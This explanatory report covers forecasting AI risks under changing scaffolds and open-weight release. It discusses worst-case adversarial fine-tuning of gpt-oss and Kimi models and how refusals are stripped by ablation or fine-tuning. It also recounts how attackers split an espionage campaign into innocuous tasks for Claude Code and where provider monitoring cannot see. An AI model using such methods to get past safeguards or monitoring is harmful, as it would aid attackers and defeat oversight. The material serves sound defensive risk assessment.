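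Chance differences between runs can be mistaken for an effect of the scaffold. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with seven models and three coding scaffolds. Swapping the scaffold typically changed the pass-or-fail result on 13% of the hard tasks, but rerunning the tests without changing anything also changed 13%. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new scaffold has invalidated an old forecast therefore needs to rerun the old setup too.

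A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on a public leaderboard that records both accuracy and cost. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds made a given level of accuracy about 100 times cheaper, which they equate to roughly two years of progress in model efficiency. But on one benchmark, the same switch made some models more accurate and others less, so an evaluator can't assume that an improvement in one model will carry over to another.

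### Models trained for one scaffold

Fine-tuning can make a model depend on a particular scaffold. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four open-weight models, which other developers had fine-tuned as coding agents, in four scaffolds each. They did the same with the two base models from which the four derive. The table shows the percentage of software problems each model solved.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
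|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one scaffold that its developers had not trained it in. The gap between a fine-tuned model's best and worst scores was 28 to 44 points, compared with 21 and 14 points for the base models. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the extra variation and suggest that the models had learned the planning patterns of their training scaffold.

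However, the base models had fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B's score in its worst scaffold was 72% below its best, a larger relative drop than three of the four fine-tuned models had. The fine-tuned models also beat their base models in every scaffold, with one exception. SWE-Lego solved only 8.4% of the problems in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't read the format of the model's tool calls. That score is a poor measure of what the model can do, and someone who fixed the format might raise it several-fold without changing the weights. A forecast of a dangerous capability based on such a test would be far too low.

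Rewriting a scaffold doesn't always improve a model's performance. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one AI model repeatedly rewrite the scaffold of another and kept the edits that passed a test. The task was trip planning, scored from 0 to 1. Gemma 4 12B's score rose by 0.019, less than the 0.035 they considered distinguishable from noise. Three other small models also had no measurable gain. But Qwen3.5-4B improved from 0.16 to 0.30 on tasks not used in the rewriting, and most of the other models improved as well.

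Measurements taken before the scaffolds were rewritten distinguished the models that gained from those that didn't. Qwen3.5-4B had often repeated the same action or run out of steps before delivering a plan, which a better scaffold can prevent. Gemma already delivered its plans, but many were poor, and the new scaffold did little to improve them. The three other small models wrote plans so bad that delivering more of them hardly helped. An evaluator could look for the same signs before release to forecast whether a model would gain much from better scaffolds. The pattern may not hold for every model, because Tian and colleagues base it on only nine series of experiments and one way of improving scaffolds.

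Changing a scaffold without checking the result can make the agent worse. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which an agent's accuracy fell from about 66% to 56% when researchers always adopted the winning edit, but stayed at 66% when they first weighed the edit's gains against the tasks it made the agent fail.

### Scaffolds and propensities

A scaffold can also change what a model tends to do. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored about 60,000 answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

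Much of that drop may come from how safety was measured. When the third scaffold split a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies treated it as an open-ended question. Gringras found that switching between these two formats changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold, partly because the two kinds of answer need different scoring methods.

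The effect also varied widely between models. On the flattery questions, the third scaffold lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. An evaluator who subtracted the average of 7.3 points from both scores would have underestimated the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 and predicted a drop for Llama 4 when its score rose. Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each combination of model and scaffold. The developer can do that for its own products, but it can't test scaffolds that its customers haven't written yet.

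### An attack framework built around Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had built its own framework around Claude Code, used it to try to break into about thirty companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. It misled the model about the purpose of the work and gave it small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

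Anthropic had no control over the attackers' framework, but it could see how they used Claude. Over ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts it identified and warned the organizations affected. It later improved its automated detection. A test of whether Claude would agree to attack a company would not have predicted this misuse, because the attackers never gave Claude the attack as a single request.

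Monitoring did not prevent the first break-ins, and it covered only part of what the attackers did. A provider sees the text that a customer's scaffold sends to the model, including any tool results, but not what the scaffold does between requests. Anthropic notes that it can see only the use of Claude. Banning the accounts cut the attackers off from Claude, but they still had their framework and could try to connect it to another model.

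If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen what they were doing and would have had no accounts to ban. The victims might still have noticed the break-ins, but they could not have stopped the attackers from using the model. A host can also limit how many tokens each customer uses, which restricts what customers can gain by running the model for longer but also hinders honest customers with long jobs. Someone who runs downloaded weights is limited only by the cost of computing.

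### How long a safety margin lasts

Since evaluators can't test future scaffolds, Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety margin by treating the measured capability as a minimum and adding protections before the model reaches a dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and a capability threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

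Suppose a model would become dangerous if its capability rose by a factor of M, and better scaffolds multiply its capability by g every year. The margin then lasts

t = log M / log g

years. An evaluator who tests a model with a small token budget may measure a time horizon of 2 hours. If the danger begins at 20 hours, the margin appears to be tenfold. But if a larger budget would already raise the horizon to 14 hours, as in AISI's measurements, the real margin on the day of release is only 20/14, or about 1.4. The growth rates in the table are invented.

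| Growth from better scaffolds | Apparent margin (tenfold) lasts | Real margin (1.4-fold) lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 5.7 years | 11 months |
| 2 times a year | 3.3 years | 6 months |
| 4 times a year | 1.7 years | 3 months |

Nobody knows the growth rate. Davidson and colleagues listed it as a question for future research in 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues say their leaderboard data can't show how scaffolds have improved over time. On the Alignment Forum, Eli and Joel tried to forecast future gains to aid risk assessments, but they describe the work as incomplete and partly guesswork. A developer that promises a margin of a certain size therefore can't say how long that margin will last.

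A margin is also less useful for propensities. A scaffold shifted Opus's behavior on the flattery questions by 17 points, and a margin of that size around a forecast of 99 refusals in 100 would allow for as few as 82.

The developer of a hosted model needs a smaller margin. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer that monitors its model's use can restrict features or access when it sees a risky enhancement. It can also retest the model every few months with the best scaffolds available and strengthen the filters when the margin runs low. Anyone can retest an open-weight model too, but the developer can't add protections to copies that people have already downloaded, so the original margin has to last as long as people use those copies. Running out of margin matters less once other models with the same dangerous capability are freely available, because the old weights then add little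 risk.

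## Forecasting without control: worst-case tests of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't know who will download it, what they will train it on or which scaffolds they will write, so the developer can predict little about what the model will do. But an evaluator can estimate the most harmful thing other people could make the model do by modifying it before release, as an attacker might afterwards, and measuring the result.

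### A maximum over modifications

For a model with weights w, the worst case is

W(B) = max C(a(w)) over all a in A(B)

C is a score for a dangerous ability, such as the share of hacking tasks the model solves. Each a is a way of modifying the model or the scaffold around it, and A(B) contains every modification an attacker with budget B could make. The budget covers skill and data as well as money. Suppose a model solves 5% of the tasks as released because it refuses the others. Removing its refusals raises this to 30%, further training on hacking raises it to 35%, and adding better tools raises it to 42%. If budget B covers all these changes and no other modification within it scores higher, W(B) is 42%.

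The attacker also needs the modified model to remain useful. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) therefore counts a defense as successful if it stops the model from complying with harmful requests, or if forcing the model to comply makes it lose its general ability.

The formula contains no term for monitoring, rollback or updates. If W(B) is below the dangerous level, the forecast holds for every copy, whoever owns it, until somebody exceeds the assumed budget. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.AI, adopt this approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They identified which rules in an existing set of safety rules assume the developer can still restrict, monitor or withdraw the model, and proposed replacements.

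They also describe four kinds of attacker. Ordinary users rely on published bypass tools, and skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it, and the best-funded groups have resources comparable to the developer's own. But an ordinary user can download what a professional team has published. The evaluator should therefore set B by the most capable group that might publish its work, even if the main worry is amateurs.

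Nobody can try every modification, so the best score an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on W(B). A worst-case test can therefore prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. It also doesn't estimate how often people will use the ability, or how much accidental damage, such as emergent misalignment, will occur. Evaluators have to test for such damage separately.

Evaluators can also miss an ability because of how they ask the questions. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained two copies of a small model to refuse geography questions. Both refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. The researchers then asked a yes-or-no question about each of a set of candidate answers. When the right answer was among the candidates, the models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.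 This method would not have helped an attacker much, because the weaker model that supplied the candidates was right about as often by itself. But it shows that the models still had knowledge that a test using only direct questions would have missed.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that a determined attacker won't use the released version unmodified. They therefore tried to make a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

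The imagined attacker knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a model of this quality from scratch. That limit is sensible because anyone who could build one would not need OpenAI's weights.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained it further in each field, giving it a web browser for biology and a computer terminal for hacking. The team compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and in biology also with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

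| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how in biology | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
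| Four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both solved none without hints | Not compared |

On the written questions about biological attacks, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the modifications, it scored higher than the human experts, whose baseline was about 20%. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have reported no ability. However, even the modified model was worse than experts at finding protocol errors.

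The hacking results hardly changed. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and the model seldom used the browser. Other methods, such as letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, each added at most four percentage points. The team estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, but one trying to break into a live network probably could not.

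Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High in both fields. Since the modified gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, the team concluded that gpt-oss was below High too. It also judged that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of existing open models without advancing the frontier much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, along with considerations such as threat models and available safeguards.

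The comparison with o3 ranks the models but doesn't measure how far they are from the threshold. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent product as High in biology, so the threshold may not have been far above o3. The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates the added risk. The team had not fine-tuned those models, so the scores it used understated their worst cases.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people later made hundreds of versions of the model without refusals. This does not contradict OpenAI's forecast, because OpenAI had assumed that attackers would remove the refusals.

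### Leaving hacking out of the training

If the worst case is too dangerous, a developer can try to reduce the danger by keeping the dangerous skill out of the weights. Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's Kimi blog describes as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as this training went on, and traced the improvement to security material in two of the later stages. For the open release, it removed that material and kept the general programming tasks.

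Moonshot then tested the model in-house on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
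| K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But that reversed only a sixth of the unfiltered version's gain over K3, which was about 57 percentage points. The model apparently learned most of what it needed to write attacks from general programming practice.

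Even the 9.5-point difference may be partly chance. All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If there were 21, the unfiltered version solved 19 and the released one 17. A difference of two tasks would be too small to show that the filtering worked, though the improvement over K3, from 7 tasks to 17, would still be clear.

Moonshot compared two models as it had trained them, so the comparison doesn't show what an attacker could do with the released one. Neither Constantin nor Maier mentions trying to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning, and nobody appears to have published such a test by early December 2026. The 81% is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. There are reasons to expect that the skill would come back easily. Moonshot filtered only later stages of training, so whatever K3 had already learned about security was still in the weights, and the model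 kept the programming ability that attacks depend on. An attacker might also use DeepSeek's model instead, since it did slightly better on the same test.

Moonshot justified the release by comparing its model with others. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. That comparison leaves out the safeguards on hosted models, so an ability that is tolerable there may be more dangerous in published weights.

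### Whether removed skills come back

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tested whether removed skills could be restored in small models. They used the programming language Perl as a harmless substitute for a dangerous skill and tried to make Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, forget Perl without losing Python or Bash. This method, called unlearning, tries to remove a skill from a finished model, whereas filtering tries to prevent the model from learning it.

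Editing all 36 layers of the model reduced its Perl skill gradually at first, then suddenly. The share of Perl problems it solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, each a small update of the weights. Such a collapse is hard to stop at the right moment, and in several runs the model lost too much of its Bash skill before it had lost enough of its Perl skill. Editing one layer removed enough Perl skill in all five runs without measurable damage to the other languages. But training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost skill in all five.

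The researchers also tried to make refusals harder to remove. One known attack finds the direction in a model's internal activity that produces refusals and deletes it. Models trained to resist this attack still refused 89% to almost 100% of requests after it, while ordinary models refused none. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model. After eight steps, the fewest they tried, every model had largely stopped refusing. An evaluator who had tried only the first attack would have forecast that the refusals would survive.

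Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning alone can't justify an open release today. Their models were far smaller than the leading ones, and a skill like Perl may be easier to restore than a long laboratory procedure. But other researchers have had similar results. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey led by Stephen Casper, developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but other people's attacks have broken even the best defenses within several hundred steps.

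Filtering the training data from the start has done better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and their colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data. The survey reports that the models knew much less about the subject and resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues cite this and later studies as evidence that such filtering does not harm performance on unrelated tasks.

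According to the survey, thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining the right data may be harder, but nobody knows how much that would slow an attacker down. A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the model answered questions about biological threats well when it had a text that contained the answers, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. A worst-case test of a filtered model therefore has to give it reference texts and web access.

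Filtering doesn't always help. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data had not been halved, and found no real difference in biological ability. The survey suggests that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or tendencies such as toxicity, and that the details of the filter matter. Whether filtering can work for hacking remains an open question in the survey, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot's result suggests that filtering has a limited effect on hacking ability.

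A developer also wants good behavior to survive later training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models, mostly with 135 million weights, first on general web text, then on a target subject such as music, and finally on another subject such as chemistry. The third stage made the models forget some of what they had learned in the second. Some models had also seen some of the music data during the first stage. These models were no better at music than the others after the second stage, but they had forgotten less after the third. The pattern held in all four combinations of subjects tested, and in models with a billion weights.

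This means two models with equal scores on release day can respond very differently to fine-tuning. If the same is true of refusals, an evaluator can't tell a durable 99% refusal rate from a fragile one without fine-tuning the model and testing it again. Feng and colleagues did not test refusals or attack their models.

### How a worst-case estimate gets out of date

An estimate of W(B) describes what attackers could do with one year's methods and resources, but the weights remain available indefinitely. Falling computing costs are the easiest change to allow for. If they halved every two years, work that cost $1 million at release would cost $125,000 six years later, and many more people could afford it. Skill and data can become easier to obtain more suddenly. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice could not have assembled some of their training material, but a novice would no longer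 need to if an expert published a similar collection.

New attack methods are harder to predict. According to the survey, tests have focused mainly on fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by deleting parts of a model, merging it with another or storing its weights less precisely. Researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant models against these methods. A new method adds members to A(B), so W(B) can rise even if the budget stays the same.

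Better scaffolds also raise a model's capabilities. The gpt-oss team used simple ones, and many of the model's hacking failures came from poor time management, mistakes with tools, and giving up too early. A better scaffold can prevent some of these failures, as in Tian and colleagues' experiments. The hacking estimate for gpt-oss may therefore have been more fragile than the biology estimate, where the model fell short of experts in spotting errors. OpenAI gained no more than four points from extra methods, which is evidence against this, but only for the methods of 2025.

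Attackers can also combine models. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested two open-weight models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek v4 Pro was the weaker hacker by itself, but it approached the scenarios differently from GLM 5.1, so the two together could do more than GLM 5.1 alone. A worst-case test of DeepSeek's model by itself would have missed this. If S stands for the other models an attacker can obtain, the evaluator needs

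W(B, S) = max C(a(w, S)) over all a in A(B)

and S grows with every release.

The added risk of a release can meanwhile fall as stronger models become available. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that open models' lag in cyber capabilities was six to ten months at the start of 2025 and is now four to seven, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. A forecast that a release "adds little" can therefore become more accurate over time, even if the model's own worst case has risen and made a forecast that it is harmless less accurate.

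Comparing new models with existing ones also has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the best open one, a series of small increases can produce a dangerous model. At 3% per release, capability doubles after 24 releases, though no single developer has added much. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well. The comparisons can also be imprecise. In a British and American assessment of Kimi K3, NIST, the US standards agency, gave the model's hacking ability an unusually wide margin of error because the estimate relied on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

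### Whether such testing is good enough

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels object to how OpenAI used its test. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models, so the standard shifts as those models change, and it applied its own policy without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues argue that without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

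SecureBio, an outside group, took part in OpenAI's biology tests but had no say in the release. Better tests alone would not answer the rest of the objection, which is about who sets the standard and who makes the decision. As of March 2026, the survey identified no leading open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

The survey's authors have a more technical worry. They list 16 open problems, many of which affect whether anyone can trust a worst-case estimate.

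| Area | Number | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Which harms filtering prevents, how to filter at scale, and which abilities arise from harmless data |
| Resistance to tampering | 3 | How to remove knowledge durably, edit a model's beliefs without side effects, and stop it from using dangerous information it looks up |
| Tests under tampering | 4 | How to standardize tests, which modifications to try, which attacks and defenses matter most, and how to test thousands of models |
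| Staged release | 3 | How to keep part of a model private, how to make that fast enough, and whether special hardware or encryption could help |
| Provenance | 3 | How to identify a model and trace what people have done to it |

The problems with testing affect forecasts most directly. A fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and settings, and a defense that withstands one version can fail against another. Researchers don't yet know which attacks they can safely leave out of their tests. Without a common set of test attacks, a developer could train its model to withstand the usual ones and get a reassuring result from a superficial safeguard. Two groups have published toolkits that apply several kinds of tampering, but neither covers all the known kinds.

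Worst-case testing is useful to a forecaster even though, according to the survey, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The forecaster can compare the cost of undoing a safeguard with the cost of getting the same ability elsewhere. If an attacker needs $5 million to make a model dangerous and could buy equivalent help for $1 million, publishing the weights adds little risk. Proud and Fram's goal is likewise to raise the cost as far as possible without destroying related useful skills.

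A large improvement from the released model to the modified one also shows how much the developer was relying on safeguards that outsiders can remove. For gpt-oss, the improvement was very large on questions about biological attacks and close to zero on hacking.

Evaluators can partly check for missed attacks by increasing their own budget and watching the score, though this can't reveal an entirely new method. If ten times as much effort no longer raises the score, an attacker using similar methods probably won't do much better. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the evaluator should add a margin to the risk estimate or advise against release. The gpt-oss team ran this check on biology questions by sampling many answers and taking the most common one, which didn't help.

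### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model's worst case can delay releasing the weights, since it can't reverse that decision. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In future, the weights of some models might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

Tse and colleagues describe three zones. A model is in the green zone if the risk is acceptable even after people remove its safeguards or fine-tune it for harm. Its developer can then publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access, for example to approved researchers, or offers the model only through its own servers while it studies the risks. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. They would place open-weight models in the yellow and red zones at a lower level of capability than hosted ones, because there will be no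 safeguards to reduce the risk later.

The framework's example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Approved security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this is a developer's account of its own good practice. Anthropic's test of a version without safeguards showed that the staged release did not make the model's refusals durable.

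The developer can still monitor all use during the early stages, so it can base its worst-case estimate on real attempts at misuse as well as its own ideas. The survey also suggests letting outsiders fine-tune the hosted model before the weights are published, with no restrictions on their training data, so that the developer can see what people would do with the weights. Participants would then have little reason to disguise harmful data, as they would have to on a permanent service that screens it.

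A patient attacker could still reveal nothing during the trial and wait for the weights to be released. The developer is therefore likely to learn more from the early stages about careless users and amateurs than about a government or a competent criminal group. OpenAI admitted the same gap in its monitoring of GPT-2.

Some methods might let people run a model while the developer keeps a key part of it. In a split model, some layers run on the user's computer and the others on the developer's server. According to the survey, attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and constant communication between the two machines makes the model slow. Another method encrypts the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but so far this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

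## Evaluators who have no control over release

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, it promised to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, two government institutes tested how well the model could hack. They had no power to delay the release or change the model.

An evaluator's forecasting record is easier to interpret when the evaluator has no control. Unlike Moonshot, the institutes couldn't make a forecast about K3 come true by tightening a filter, so if their forecasts hold, it won't be because they intervened.

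### The assessment of Kimi K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their results on July 23, four days before the promised release, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets toward turning 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages, into working attacks. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

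| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps of the network attack completed, on average | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | None reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

GLM-5.2 had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. The institutes tested the US models with their filters off to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the filters on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. K3 may therefore be more useful than the stronger US models to an amateur who can't get around the filters.

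The samples are small. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and no success on 41 flaws is consistent with a true rate of up to 7% on similar flaws. An attacker can also keep trying. If K3 succeeds in 10% of attempts, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run on this network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 runs at that price would cost about $1,000. The simulated network had no defenders, but a real one might have defenders who notice the first attempt.

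### What the results could predict about derivatives

Some of these results will apply to K3 for as long as the weights exist. The model has completed the simulated attack, so anyone with an unmodified copy, enough computing power and a similar scaffold can expect it to succeed sometimes. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when directed to and given initial access. Changes Moonshot makes to its hosted version won't remove that ability from downloaded copies.

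The assessment also supports a forecast that a version of K3 without refusals should do about as well on these tests as the original, because the original was not refusing the tasks, unlike gpt-oss, which refused questions about biological attacks.

The institutes' testing gives much less guidance about versions of K3 that somebody trains further. They didn't report fine-tuning K3, and they ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. UK AISI planned to test it again once the weights were out. The Decoder suggests one reason to expect that further training would make K3 better at hacking. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, which would contain few examples of hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. If that is why K3 was weak at hacking, someone who has such examples could train it to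 be stronger.

Moonshot itself produced a much stronger derivative, K3.1 Pro, three months later. Scores on Moonshot's own hacking test can't be compared with ExploitBench scores, but anyone who had used the July results to predict how K3's derivatives would perform would have been badly wrong by October.

Moonshot's test also shows that K3 is more capable than its score of zero on the last stage of ExploitBench might suggest. Like that stage, Moonshot's tasks required running an attacker's code, and K3 solved a third of them. K3 had some help on those tasks, and Chrome's engine, V8, is probably a harder target than most. The zero therefore applies mainly to attacks on V8 and is weak evidence about software in general.

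### Who has to keep watch in the European Union

The institutes could not monitor K3's users, and Moonshot cannot monitor downloaded copies, so someone else would have to monitor them. The European Union's AI Act divides some of this work among developers, people who modify models, and companies that build products with them.

The developer of a general-purpose model has the most duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says this developer must assess and reduce the risks continuously, from the start of the main training run until people stop using the model. A developer that publishes the weights still has this duty, though it loses most of the means of fulfilling it. The Commission also won't remove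 a model from this category because of its safeguards, so the classification depends on something like untreated risk in medicine, the risk before anyone intervenes.

A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Developers who follow its safety chapter monitor their models after release, and the suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, and watching code repositories and public forums. Several of these methods work for open weights, but like OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2, they would probably miss a careful criminal.

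Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training computation uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model with systemic risk. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an interface, whether the customer or the provider counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

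The Commission drew this line because it considers that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is the purpose of a worst-case test.

A third of the original computation is an enormous amount of fine-tuning. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier who retrains all its weights would therefore need about 5 trillion more tokens to reach the one-third threshold. The low-compute runs in which Cao and colleagues weakened models' refusals used 1,600 examples each. At 500 tokens per example, that is 800,000 tokens, about a six-millionth of the 5 trillion.

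The test makes more sense for capabilities, since adding a new skill usually takes more data and computation than removing a refusal. It is also only a guide. According to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, officials would judge each case individually, so a small modification that greatly increased the risk could still make its developer a provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* tells developers that most fine-tuning will not make them providers, and few people who fine-tune a model will expect to become one.

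These rules are in force, although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The company that provides the system will have to collect data on how it performs for as long as people use it, and the organizations that use it will have to monitor it and report serious incidents. This is a good substitute for monitoring by the model's developer, because a bank that scores loan applications with a downloaded model can see every decision the model makes and the developer cannot.

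However, most of these duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the deadline is now August 2, 2028. The EU postponed these rules because the technical standards weren't ready, but it did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

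### Approving a procedure for changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve medical software that will change after approval. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In its December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. It has to submit a new application for a significant change outside the plan.

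A company might, for example, plan to retrain software that reads chest X-rays whenever it gets images from new hospitals. The plan would specify which images the company may use, how it will test each new version and how many tumors that version must find. If a version fails, the company keeps the old one. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, changes to high-risk systems that keep learning don't trigger a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first one.

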